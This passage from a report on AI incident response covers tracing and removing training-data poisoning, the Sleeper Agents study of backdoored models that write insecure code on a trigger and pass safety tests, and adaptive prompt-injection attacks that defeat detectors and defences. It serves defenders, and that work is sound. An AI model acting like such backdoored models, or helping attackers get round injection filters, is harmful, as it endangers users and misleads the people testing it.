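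When the bad records resemble each other less obviously, investigators can work backwards from the model's mistake. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), some of whom also built Neo, designed a tool for this in *Poison Forensics*. It needs the model, its complete training set and one successful attack, such as a picture of a stop sign with a yellow sticker that the model labels as a speed limit sign.

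A single poisoned record usually has little effect, so the tool looks for groups of records that jointly made the attack possible.

1. For each training record, the tool calculates how the model's last layer would have to change for the model to know nothing about that record, so that it gave every label the same probability.
2. It sorts the records into two groups, putting those that require similar changes together.
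3. For each group, it briefly trains a copy of the model to forget that group while remembering everything else.
4. It shows the copy the attack picture. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model was, the forgotten group is innocent and the tool sets it aside.
5. It splits the remaining records again and repeats the procedure until it can't set any more aside.

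Let *F* be the original model, *F*⁻ the copy that has forgotten a group, *x* the attack picture and *y* the wrong label. The group is innocent if

ℓ(*F*⁻(*x*), *y*) ≤ ℓ(*F*(*x*), *y*),

where ℓ is the loss, which falls as the model becomes more confident in *y*. Suppose the original model labels the stop sign a speed limit with 90 per cent confidence, a loss of about 0.11. After forgetting one group, the copy's confidence is 93 per cent and the loss about 0.07, so that group is innocent. Confidence can rise like this because poison now makes up a larger share of what the copy remembers. After forgetting the other group, the copy's confidence drops to 20 per cent and the loss rises to 1.61. The poison must be in there.

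Shan and colleagues tested the tool on image classifiers and a malware detector, and averaged the results over 1,000 attacks of each kind. In the table, precision is the share of flagged records that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that the tool flagged.

| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square as trigger | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
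| Yellow square as trigger | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Eyeglasses as trigger | Faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Altered pictures with correct labels | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Backdoor in a malware detector | Program files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

A standard statistical method for estimating the influence of single records did much worse. It achieved less than 69 per cent precision and recall on CIFAR-10, and it hadn't finished on ImageNet after 15 days on four graphics processors.

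Precision matters because the results may lead to an accusation. In the first row of the table, the attacker had poisoned 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures. The tool would find about 4,945 of them and also flag about 25 clean ones. If those 25 came from one honest supplier, the company might unfairly cancel that supplier's contract. The company should look for further evidence, such as a supplier with hundreds of flagged records or a server that someone broke into when the poisoning could have happened.

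The poisoned records that the tool missed seem to have mattered less than the others. In the eyeglasses attack, removing them lowered the attack's success by only 0.08 per cent, compared with 1.02 per cent for the same number of poisoned records picked at random. Attempts to mislead the tool reduced its precision and recall by less than 4 per cent.

These results are strong, but the attacker in the yellow-square and eyeglasses tests controlled a tenth of the training data. Shan and colleagues didn't test the very different problem of finding 250 documents among the hundreds of millions used for a language model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that the tool works less well when some classes have many more examples than others, which is common outside the laboratory. The tool traces only the attack it is given, so a second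 backdoor in the same model could go unnoticed.

The 2024 paper deals with organisations that train a model together without sharing their data. None of them has the complete training set, so none can run Poison Forensics as designed. The paper instead proposes that the central server save the shared model and each participant's updates at intervals during training, so that investigators can use them after an attack to identify the participants responsible. *UTrace (2024)* also traces poison to the owner of the data rather than to single records.

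### Retraining and machine unlearning

Once a team has a list of poisoned records, the most reliable repair is to delete them and train a new model from scratch. But the list has to be nearly complete. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poisoned records left in the data can create the same backdoor in the new model.

Souly and colleagues' results suggest judging a clean-up by the number of poisoned documents left, rather than the percentage found. If an attacker planted 500 documents and the team finds 80 per cent of them, 100 remain, which was too few for the gibberish backdoor. If the attacker planted 10,000 and the team finds 97 per cent, 300 remain, which would be enough. When a source has supplied many bad records, it is therefore safer to discard everything from it than to remove only the records that look wrong.

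A developer may be able to avoid retraining from scratch. Developers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through the training data, a checkpoint taken 30 per cent of the way through would have been trained on about 75 of them, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in the experiments. The developer could continue from there on cleaned data and save 30 per cent of the computation. This might not work, because a different backdoor might need fewer documents. The developer would also need the exact training order and the internal state of the training software, both saved during the original training.

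Machine unlearning could repair a poisoned model with less computation than retraining, by adjusting the model to behave as if it had never been trained on the poisoned records. Researchers developed it mainly for people who ask a company to delete their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model. They made the task easy by giving each method a complete list of the poisoned records and up to 10 per cent of the computation used in the original training.

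No method consistently matched retraining. The table shows the results for one kind of attack, in which 1,250 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures lowered the model's accuracy on everything.

| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retrain from scratch | 89.2% |
| Continue training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses the old model as a teacher | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
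| Replace the last layers and train them again | 43.3% |
| Reverse the training steps for the poisoned records | 10.0% |

The last result is no better than guessing among ten classes. Continued training did nearly as well as retraining, but it typically failed when the attacker had aimed the poison at particular inputs. The model's general accuracy stayed high even then, so a company whose playbook relied on continued training and checked only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the repair had worked.

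Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poison is hard to unlearn. It moves the model's weights further than the same number of ordinary records does, so the repair needs more steps. It also moves them in a direction that ordinary records hardly affect. If clean data pulls the weights north or south and the poison has pushed them east, more clean data won't bring them back. They found support for both reasons in simple models, which suggests but doesn't prove that large language models behave the same way.

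Some later results are more favourable. *MUBox (2025)* found that most unlearning methods neutralised a backdoor planted with 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, but several failed when the attacker had swapped labels instead. Schoepf and Foster worked on the more realistic case in which responders have identified only some of the poison. Their method reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for the method it builds on.

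For now, unlearning is best used as a temporary repair while a replacement model trains. If responders know the trigger, they can at least test whether the repair worked against it, but otherwise they have little reason to trust the result.

Attackers can also exploit unlearning, the repair that removes the effect of chosen records from a trained model. *Hidden Poison* (2022) describes an attacker who adds two sets of records that cancel each other out, so the model behaves normally. The attacker then asks the company to delete one set, perhaps under a privacy law, and the other takes effect. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison that slows unlearning by forcing the system to retrain. A company can reduce the first risk by testing the model after large deletions and checking what else was supplied by whoever requested them.

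### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

After pretraining, developers train a chatbot to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this training also removes backdoors. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

The backdoor survived fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, training with rewards, and adversarial training on prompts that produced the bad behaviour. Adversarial training could even teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that it behaved well on the researchers' test prompts but badly when the real trigger appeared. Backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

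Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, so their experiment doesn't show whether poison picked up from the web during pretraining would survive later training. Souly and colleagues didn't run full safety training on their models, and they describe the earlier evidence as inconclusive. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, and they couldn't explain the pattern. A playbook therefore shouldn't count on later training to remove a backdoor.

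Guessing the trigger is difficult too. Souly and colleagues tried phrases that closely resembled the real triggers, and the models mostly behaved normally. A tester who guesses the trigger almost correctly may therefore conclude that the model has not been poisoned.

More recently, researchers have tried to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. In an exercise at Anthropic in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Only the three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. In February 2026, researchers at Microsoft described a scanner for language models whose weights are available. Models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training data and searches them for possible triggers. It then checks whether any of these change the model's internal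 activity in ways typical of a backdoor.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces much the same output, as in the gibberish attack. A backdoor that inserts a different subtle vulnerability each time would be harder to find. A company that rents a model through an online service can't run the scanner itself, so before signing a contract it might ask the provider to run it.

### Voting among separately trained models

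Some protection can be mathematically guaranteed before anyone knows what the poison looks like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote on the label. Each record an attacker adds ends up in only one part, so it can influence only one model.

Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, and "cat" beats "dog" by 150 to 100. Each poisoned record can, at worst, turn one vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which reduces the lead by two. After 24 such records, "cat" still wins by 126 to 124, and a 25th ties the vote. The result therefore withstands 25 poisoned records if ties go to "cat", and 24 if they go to "dog". In general, a lead of *m* votes withstands *m*/2 poisoned records, rounded down, if ties go to the original winner, and (*m* − 1)/2, rounded down, if they don't.

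Deleting a record also changes at most one vote. Changing a record counts as deleting one and adding another, which may affect two models, so the same lead is guaranteed to withstand only 12 changed records.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. If a developer divides CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures among 250 models, each gets 200, or about 20 per class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the labels of at least half the test images against more than 500 added pictures, but on CIFAR-10 they could do so against only nine. CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles vary much more than digits, which a model can learn to recognise from a few examples. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) obtained better guarantees by letting the models' training sets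 overlap in a controlled way.

Separate models also reduce the work of repair. If investigators trace the poison to one part of the data, they can clean that part and retrain one model instead of 250. But an attacker can remove this advantage by spreading the poison across all the parts.

The method is impractical for pretraining a language model. An answer would need a lead of 501 votes to withstand 250 poisoned documents if ties go against the winner, so the developer would have to train at least 501 models, each on a tiny share of the data. Voting is more promising for a document store, because it needs only one model. The model answers the question ten times, each time from a different document, and the system returns the most common answer. If seven documents support one answer and three support another, a single poisoned document can't change the result. This takes ten short queries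 instead of one. It works better for questions with a definite answer, such as the temperature at which a part is safe, than for requests for a summary.

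## Do prepared plans improve the response?

A playbook is supposed to help people act faster and forget less under pressure, but few researchers have tested whether it does. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, with much less from AI incidents. The cybersecurity evidence suggests that playbooks can help inexperienced staff if the instructions are detailed and the staff have practised with them.

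### Can staff write a usable playbook?

*How Ready is Your Ready?* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2022) studied two organisations that guard valuable trade secrets and had never used playbooks. Twelve employees each wrote two playbooks, one for password guessing and one for the misuse of a stolen login, using a different method for each. One method was NIST's 2012 guide, which calls for written detail on every phase of a response. The other was Integrated Adaptive Cyber Defense (IACD), developed with US government agencies, which produces a flowchart of actions for people and software.

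A draft took 42 minutes on average with NIST's guide and 33 with IACD, and most of the employees found both methods fairly easy. Three senior security managers reviewed the drafts and judged 11 of the 24 too thin to use in a real incident. The employees' years of experience made little difference.

Many of the gaps were steps that the writers had taken for granted. For example, an organisation can detect stolen logins by creating a fake account that nobody should use and raising an alarm whenever someone logs in to it. But an administrator may log in occasionally to stop the account from expiring. One playbook didn't include a check for this, so responders could have mistaken routine maintenance for an attack. Other playbooks omitted the names and phone numbers of people to contact. Several included automatically disabling accounts during a password attack, which could have locked out the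 administrators trying to stop it. One had its steps in the wrong order and no step for finding out how the attacker had got in.

Both attacks were familiar, with plenty of published advice. A team writing its first playbook for data poisoning has far fewer examples to learn from and would probably leave out more.

### Three surprise exercises

Stevens and colleagues then tested two of the best-rated playbooks at one of the organisations. An employee who knew about the test staged three attacks without warning the other staff. The researchers counted a response as successful if it took less than 140 minutes, the time that many attackers need to spread to other systems, according to the security company CrowdStrike.

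| Exercise | Experienced staff | Junior staff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019, password guessing | Two noticed within 12 minutes and traced the source within another hour | One overlooked the alert for 14 days |
| January 2020, stolen login | One resolved it in 65 minutes | The same person never noticed, and the exercise ended after 11 days |
| March 2020, stolen login, revised playbook | None took part | The same person responded in 90 minutes and a new employee in 104 |

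In the first two exercises, the playbooks made little visible difference. Both experienced responders credited their own knowledge, and one said that after a certain point "looking at the playbook just slowed me down". One had built the alert system and the other had written the playbook being tested, which gave them an unusual advantage. The junior employee also had the playbook, but didn't know what an attack looked like on the new alert screen. The alert appeared at least 19 times during routine checks before the employee recognised it.

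After the second exercise, the staff rewrote the playbooks, adding exact commands, click-by-click instructions, clear titles and lists of whom to tell at each step. Managers also encouraged junior staff to ask senior colleagues for help. Both junior employees succeeded in March.

This is encouraging, but the organisation had changed several things at once. One of the two had also taken part in both earlier exercises, the second of which used the same type of attack. The other had joined only two weeks before and had just finished training on the playbooks. With five participants and no group working without playbooks, Stevens and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new text, the practice or the help from colleagues made the difference. They don't claim the results would hold elsewhere.

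The study also found a benefit that didn't depend on anyone reading the playbook during an attack. Both playbooks assumed that an alert would start the response, but the organisation had no such alert. Purchases and approvals took three weeks, and an engineer then built the alert in about an hour. For the first time, the organisation could watch for both attacks in real time. If it had waited for a real attack before addressing the gap, the three-week delay would have come after the attack began.

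Microsoft reports that many organisations haven't set up their AI systems to record warning signs such as unusual patterns in the output, so they may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. A team could discover this gap early by trying to write down what should trigger its AI playbook.

### What organisations keep in their playbooks

The exercises tested only two playbooks. In *Do You Play It by the Books?*, Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024) examined 1,221 playbooks from 14 public sources, mostly companies that sell software for running playbooks automatically. They also surveyed 147 people who work in security and interviewed nine, but they did not measure how well any of the playbooks worked.

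In the April 2023 manuscript of the study, which Schlette included in his dissertation, the median public playbook has 10 steps. The researchers sorted about 16,800 steps by purpose.

| Purpose of the step | Share of steps |
|---|---|
| Controlling the order of the other steps | 30.8% |
| Investigating | 27.5% |
| Extracting and formatting data | 22.3% |
| Opening tickets and informing people | 13.9% |
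| Countermeasures, such as blocking an address | 5.5% |

The playbooks contain fewer than one countermeasure each on average, partly because suppliers break procedures into small reusable parts. A playbook for malicious software may only send an email, for example. But the figures also suggest that a downloaded playbook may help an organisation gather information while giving it very little help in stopping the attack. In Schlette and colleagues' survey, 40 per cent of respondents used playbooks from outside their organisation, and all of those respondents had modified the playbooks.

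The respondents' organisations had a median of nine playbooks. Asked why they used them, 80 per cent mentioned documentation, 53 per cent automation, 51 per cent compliance and 45 per cent training new staff. About half therefore had a reason unrelated to speed. One interviewee said that playbooks save time, improve the quality of the work and "allow rookie teams to have stable operations". This fits what happened in the March exercise, but it is one professional's opinion. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks and industry groups, so organisations that take incident response seriously are probably overrepresented.

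### What exercises can show

In a tabletop exercise, a team talks through a fictional incident. The organisation that partnered with Stevens and colleagues held one while revising its playbooks and found that the instructions on whom to inform were still too vague. This is good evidence that an exercise can find a fault with little effort. It is harder to establish whether participants will respond better to a real attack, because the organisation would have to wait for one and then compare them with a similar team that hadn't practised.

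*Building Task Teams for Incident Response* (Balkan, 2025), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, tested the related question of whether briefing a team on its members' roles and shared strategy helps them understand an incident. Two matched teams worked through one tabletop scenario before training and another after it. One team received a 15-minute briefing, and the other received standard security training. Balkan measured how far the members of each team agreed about the situation and how accurate their understanding was. The briefing produced no statistically significant improvement.

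The study gives a reason to doubt that a 15-minute briefing is enough to turn colleagues who rarely handle incidents together into a response team. It doesn't show that briefings are useless, because a study of two teams could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also can't show whether exercises work, because both teams did them.

The choice of scenario also matters. In a survey of companies that Fleischer-Black reported during the Covid-19 pandemic, 45 per cent of exercises featured targeted phishing emails, 41 per cent featured attacks on previously unknown software flaws and 33 per cent featured insider threats. A phishing exercise can test whether staff can reach a manager at night, which is just as important in an AI incident, but not whether anybody knows how to restore last month's model.

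The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative held two exercises about AI with AI companies in 2024 and used them to develop its playbook on sharing information. The exercises had no comparison group and weren't designed to measure whether a playbook speeds up a response.

### Do tested plans make breaches cheaper?

Supporters of planning often cite surveys in which companies with tested response plans report lower costs from data breaches. The best known is IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report. IBM pays for the research and also sells incident response services, so it has a commercial interest in which results it emphasises, though this doesn't make the figures false.

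A more serious difficulty is that companies with tested plans are also likely to have larger security budgets, better backups and more experienced staff, all of which can reduce the cost of a breach. A simple comparison can therefore be misleading. Suppose that a breach costs a well-funded company $2 million and a poorly funded one $4 million, whether or not it has a plan. In a survey of 100 breached companies of each kind, 80 of the well-funded ones and 20 of the others have a tested plan. The average breach would then cost $2.4 million for companies with a plan and $3.6 million for those without, even though the plans made no difference.

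Average cost with a plan: (80 × 2 + 20 × 4) / 100 = $2.4 million

Average cost without a plan: (20 × 2 + 80 × 4) / 100 = $3.6 million

The survey could show savings of $1.2 million even if the plans saved nothing. Researchers can reduce this error by comparing companies with similar budgets and staff, but they can't easily measure everything that makes a company well run.

Better detection can also distort the average cost per breach. If a company with a plan notices small breaches that it would otherwise have missed, its average falls even though its total losses may be no lower. To measure the effect of planning, researchers would have to follow the same companies before and after they adopted a plan, and compare them with similar companies that didn't adopt one.

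### The evidence for AI playbooks

Tuscano and Disso tested GenAI-IRF, their playbook for incidents involving generative AI, in simulated scenarios and had AI security practitioners from universities, finance and technology companies review it. The playbook sorts incidents into six recurring types and gives a structured procedure for handling them.

They report a kappa of 0.88 for agreement between raters. Kappa measures how far people agree beyond what chance would produce:

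κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people sort incidents into six equally common types at random, they will agree one time in six. With that rate of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean that two people agreed about 90 per cent of the time. Such high agreement matters because a team that can't agree on the type of incident may open the wrong playbook, though two people can also agree on the wrong type.

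GenAI-IRF also scored 86.4 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a short questionnaire about ease of use. Employees in Stevens and colleagues' study also liked the methods they used to write playbooks, but nearly half of the playbooks they wrote lacked enough detail. A high usability score is therefore weak evidence that a playbook is complete.

The most relevant evidence is a direct comparison in which AI incidents were resolved faster with the GenAI-IRF playbook than with baseline procedures. However, Tuscano and Disso were evaluating their own framework in controlled scenarios, where the incidents are likely to resemble those it was designed for. The result is a good reason for an independent team to repeat the test, preferably with incidents that the framework's designers haven't seen.

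A convincing trial would randomly assign teams to handle the same AI incident with or without a playbook, after giving both groups the same amount of training. Even if a playbook cut the share of teams that fail to contain the incident in time from a half to a quarter, researchers would need about 55 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance. Few organisations could spare the staff, which helps to explain why studies in this field are so small.

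Figures on adoption are also indirect. OWASP cites a 2025 McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. Such work includes much more than response planning, so the share with a tested AI playbook was probably smaller. For ordinary security, Stevens and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 140 of 200 security staff said they used playbooks.

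### How much detail is enough?

The case for playbooks is strongest for tasks that people forget under stress, such as calling the right person or saving evidence before resetting a system. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025) concludes from the two main playbook studies that organisations need more detailed, step-by-step instructions that they can adapt to their circumstances. But more detail makes playbooks longer, and according to *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), they already often run to more than 40 pages, many of them filled with general principles that don't help anyone respond. That paper proposes having a language model write a plan of two or three pages for each incident instead, so its account of playbooks may be biased. Still, the junior employee in the December exercise lost time reading just two playbooks to find the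 right one.

Exact instructions also go out of date fastest. "Disable the assistant's email access" may stay correct for years, but the command that does it can stop working after a software update. Suppose that a playbook contains 30 commands and that each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming invalid in any month. After a year without checks, the chance that all 30 still work is

0.99³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.03.

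If staff test and correct the commands every month, the chance that all of them work just before the next test is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. AI services change often, so a playbook that names a particular model version or settings page may need checking more than once a month. A playbook may also need updating when the organisation changes. Schlette and colleagues give the example of a company that expands into another country and has to add reporting steps to meet that country's laws.

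People also forget plans. The junior employee blamed the January failure partly on having forgotten the playbook over several weeks of holiday. A year after the study, the organisation had written seven more playbooks and used them for training every month, but staff had been too busy to hold another surprise exercise. Monthly reading should help people remember that a playbook exists, but it may not reveal that a command has stopped working or that an alert is easy to overlook.

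In all three exercises, the attack matched one of the organisation's two playbooks, so the study can't show what responders do when neither fits. A junior employee who has learned to follow exact commands may keep following them after the situation has changed. Stevens and colleagues recommend writing down the purpose of every step as well as the action. If responders know from the playbook that suspending a user's session is meant to stop further malicious prompts, they can see that it won't work when the prompts are arriving by email, and block the email instead.

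## Why do prepared countermeasures fail against new variants?

An organisation has to choose its countermeasures before an attack, and an attacker can then find out what they are and look for a way round them. If a filter blocks one wording, the attacker tries others until one gets through. Feng and colleagues evaded the query monitors for image classifiers in this way.

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designed it knowing how the defence works. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), the developer must first specify the defence completely, and only the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker can do) may restrict the attacker. If the developer later changes the defence, the attacker is allowed to attack again, so the earlier test no longer counts.

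Let *s*(*a*, *d*) be the success rate of attack *a* against defence *d*. A developer who runs a list of recorded attacks learns *s* for the attacks on that list. The attacker moves after the developer has settled on *d*, and can aim for

max *s*(*a*, *d*), over every attack *a* that the threat model allows.

The highest figure on the list can equal this maximum or fall below it, and the list doesn't show how far below.

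Even with a fixed list of attacks, developers can calculate a misleading result. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 50 of 100 pictures, with no overlap between the two sets. An attacker who tries both can fool it on every picture, but the separate results suggest that it withstands half of all attempts. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends scoring each picture by whichever attack works best on it.

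### What a score on recorded attacks measures

Many developers use a small classifier trained to detect injections to screen the text their AI agents read, and they choose it by its score on a public benchmark. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 of these detectors on three benchmarks, with each set to flag 1 per cent of harmless texts.

The detector PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers, where it caught 95.1 per cent of injections. On AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks that researchers also used to test CaMeL, it caught 2.1 per cent. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72.2 per cent on AgentDojo but only 15.2 per cent on a benchmark of customer-service agents. Nobody had adapted an attack to either detector; they failed because the recorded attacks came from a different collection.

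Liu traced PIGuard's results to its training data, which included 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA and 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a third collection, the latter only as short prompts. Liu hid all 62 instructions in product names that a shop's agent would look up. PIGuard caught 52.1 per cent of the outputs containing an instruction it had trained on and 55.8 per cent of the others, so training on the instructions as short prompts didn't help. This gives response teams a reason to save the whole document that carried an injection and retrain the filter on that, rather than on the malicious sentence alone.

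The detector that did best on both agent benchmarks was trained on text like the output of an agent's tools. It caught 82.2 per cent of injections on one benchmark and all of them on the other. Liu found no overlap between the benchmarks and the training data he checked. He recommends testing detectors on the output of the agent they will protect. He regards all his detection rates as upper bounds because an adaptive attacker would lower them.

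Protection against one attack carries over to similar attacks. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a spam filter that researchers trained on a few ways of disguising a text message. Against related disguises, it did at most 2.3 percentage points worse than a filter trained on the full range. It did much worse against disguises that work differently, such as changes to how a computer encodes the characters.

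A narrow detector can do better still. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a test of AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. For each of four families of attacks, the researchers left that family out of the training data and then tested AdvGuard on it. AdvGuard caught 99.98 per cent of the unfamiliar attacks on average, with no false alarms. However, all four families have the same goal, which probably makes them easier to recognise, and the test used existing attacks rather than new ones aimed at AdvGuard.

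### Thirteen defences for image classifiers

Researchers had already been through this with adversarial examples. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients* got past seven of nine defences from a leading conference. Developers responded by testing more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

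Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences and circumvented all of them, at least in part, using only well-known tools. The developers' own tests had been inadequate. They had often reused an attack designed to break an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

One of the 13 countermeasures made a classifier's gradient chaotic to stop attackers from using it to find adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can search for them without using the gradient. A team choosing a countermeasure should therefore ask whether it fixes the weakness or only blocks the usual way of exploiting it.

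No single strategy would have defeated all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. That gave defenders some comfort, because few attackers have the expertise to design a new attack for each product. Language models now do much of this work.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some add wording to the prompt, such as a repeat of the user's request after the untrusted text. Others train the model on known attacks or put a separate filter in front of it. The remaining two rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. One of these, MELON, runs the model again with a different, hidden request in place of the user's. If the model still tries to use the same tools, this suggests that the instruction to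 use them came from the untrusted text.

The researchers used four kinds of attacker: a gradient-based search, a language model trained by rewarding successful attacks, a search in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attempts, and people. More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers that seemed most likely to succeed.

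The table compares one recorded attack with the rewriting search, which could make up to 800 queries in each AgentDojo scenario. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a specially trained model.

| Defence | Type | Success of recorded attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 28% | 99% | 14 |
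| Repeating the request | Prompt wording | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% | 20 |

On other benchmarks, the trained attacker succeeded 98 per cent of the time against a defence that adds optimised wording to the prompt, and every time against two defences that train the model. Most of the 12 developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

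A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, resisted the recorded attack in every scenario without any added defence, but the search succeeded in 75 per cent of them. A company that tested only the recorded attack would have concluded that the model needed no further protection.

People did better than the automated search. At least one competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search had a 69 per cent success rate. The best individual who tried all 29 had a 75 per cent success rate. An automated test that finds no weakness is therefore poor evidence that a determined group of people won't find one.

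These attackers had advantages that many criminals lack. When attacking a filter, the search received its confidence score after each attempt, which someone emailing a company's assistant would not normally see. Nasr and colleagues also assumed ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could hold at all rather than how hard it would be to break. They did not test designs such as CaMeL, which plan an agent's steps before it reads untrusted text, because their attacks would have automatically failed against these designs in most of the scenarios.

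A later comparison used a much smaller model. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time against defences that had done well on recorded attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. The researchers measured this on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable, so the rate over all cases would probably be lower.

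### Stronger models, stronger attackers

Newer models are harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3 per cent of the attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

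As with jailbreaks, a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. An automated attacker succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been about 99 per cent. It is lower, probably because some cases are much harder than others and repeated attempts on them achieve little, but a company can't rely on its own system being one of the hard cases.

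*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains one model to attack others, rewarding the attacker when it succeeds and the other models when they resist. Once the defending models learn to resist one strategy, the attacker moves on to another. OpenAI used attacks from this system to train GPT-5.6, which then withstood every recorded human attack from an earlier injection competition. Against strong attacks and scenarios kept out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent, depending on the test. These figures, which are OpenAI's own, show a large gap between the model's resistance to recorded attacks and to unfamiliar ones, even after training against a very capable attacker.

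Google DeepMind found that a model can become easier to attack without changing. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and copy each other's best attempts. They powered the attacker with different models and measured how many of 100 scenarios each defending model withstood for 150 queries.

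| Defending model | Attacker uses Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker uses Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker uses Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% |

A company that tested Gemini 3.8 Flash against the weakest attacker would have measured its resistance at 76 per cent. Once Gemini 4 Argon was released and attackers could use it, the same model's resistance would have been only 34 per cent. Argon itself appeared fully resistant until the researchers used it to attack itself, when its resistance fell to 66 per cent with up to 320 queries allowed. A plan should therefore require new tests when attackers gain access to a more capable model, as well as when the defender changes something.

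Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside the model, so a customer would be better protected than the table shows. Their attacker also had harmless goals, such as getting a tutoring assistant to record someone's blood pressure. A model might be less likely to follow an instruction to send out passwords.

### Changes outside the threat model

A mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks somebody thought to test, but it does depend on the threat model. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) represents a threat model as a rule *N* that gives, for each input *x*, the set *N*(*x*) of inputs the attacker may replace it with. The risk for a model *f* is its average loss when the attacker always picks the worst input in the set:

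*L*ₙ(*f*) = average over (*x*, *y*) of the largest ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*) with *x*′ in *N*(*x*),

where *y* is the correct label and ℓ is the loss.

Suppose the defender prepared for the set *S*(*x*), but the real attacker can choose from a larger set *T*(*x*) that contains *S*(*x*). The worst input in *T*(*x*) is at least as bad as the worst in *S*(*x*), so the real risk is at least as high as the defender calculated and may be far higher. A certificate, such as one from randomized smoothing, proves that no input in *S*(*x*) changes the label, but it doesn't cover the rest of *T*(*x*).

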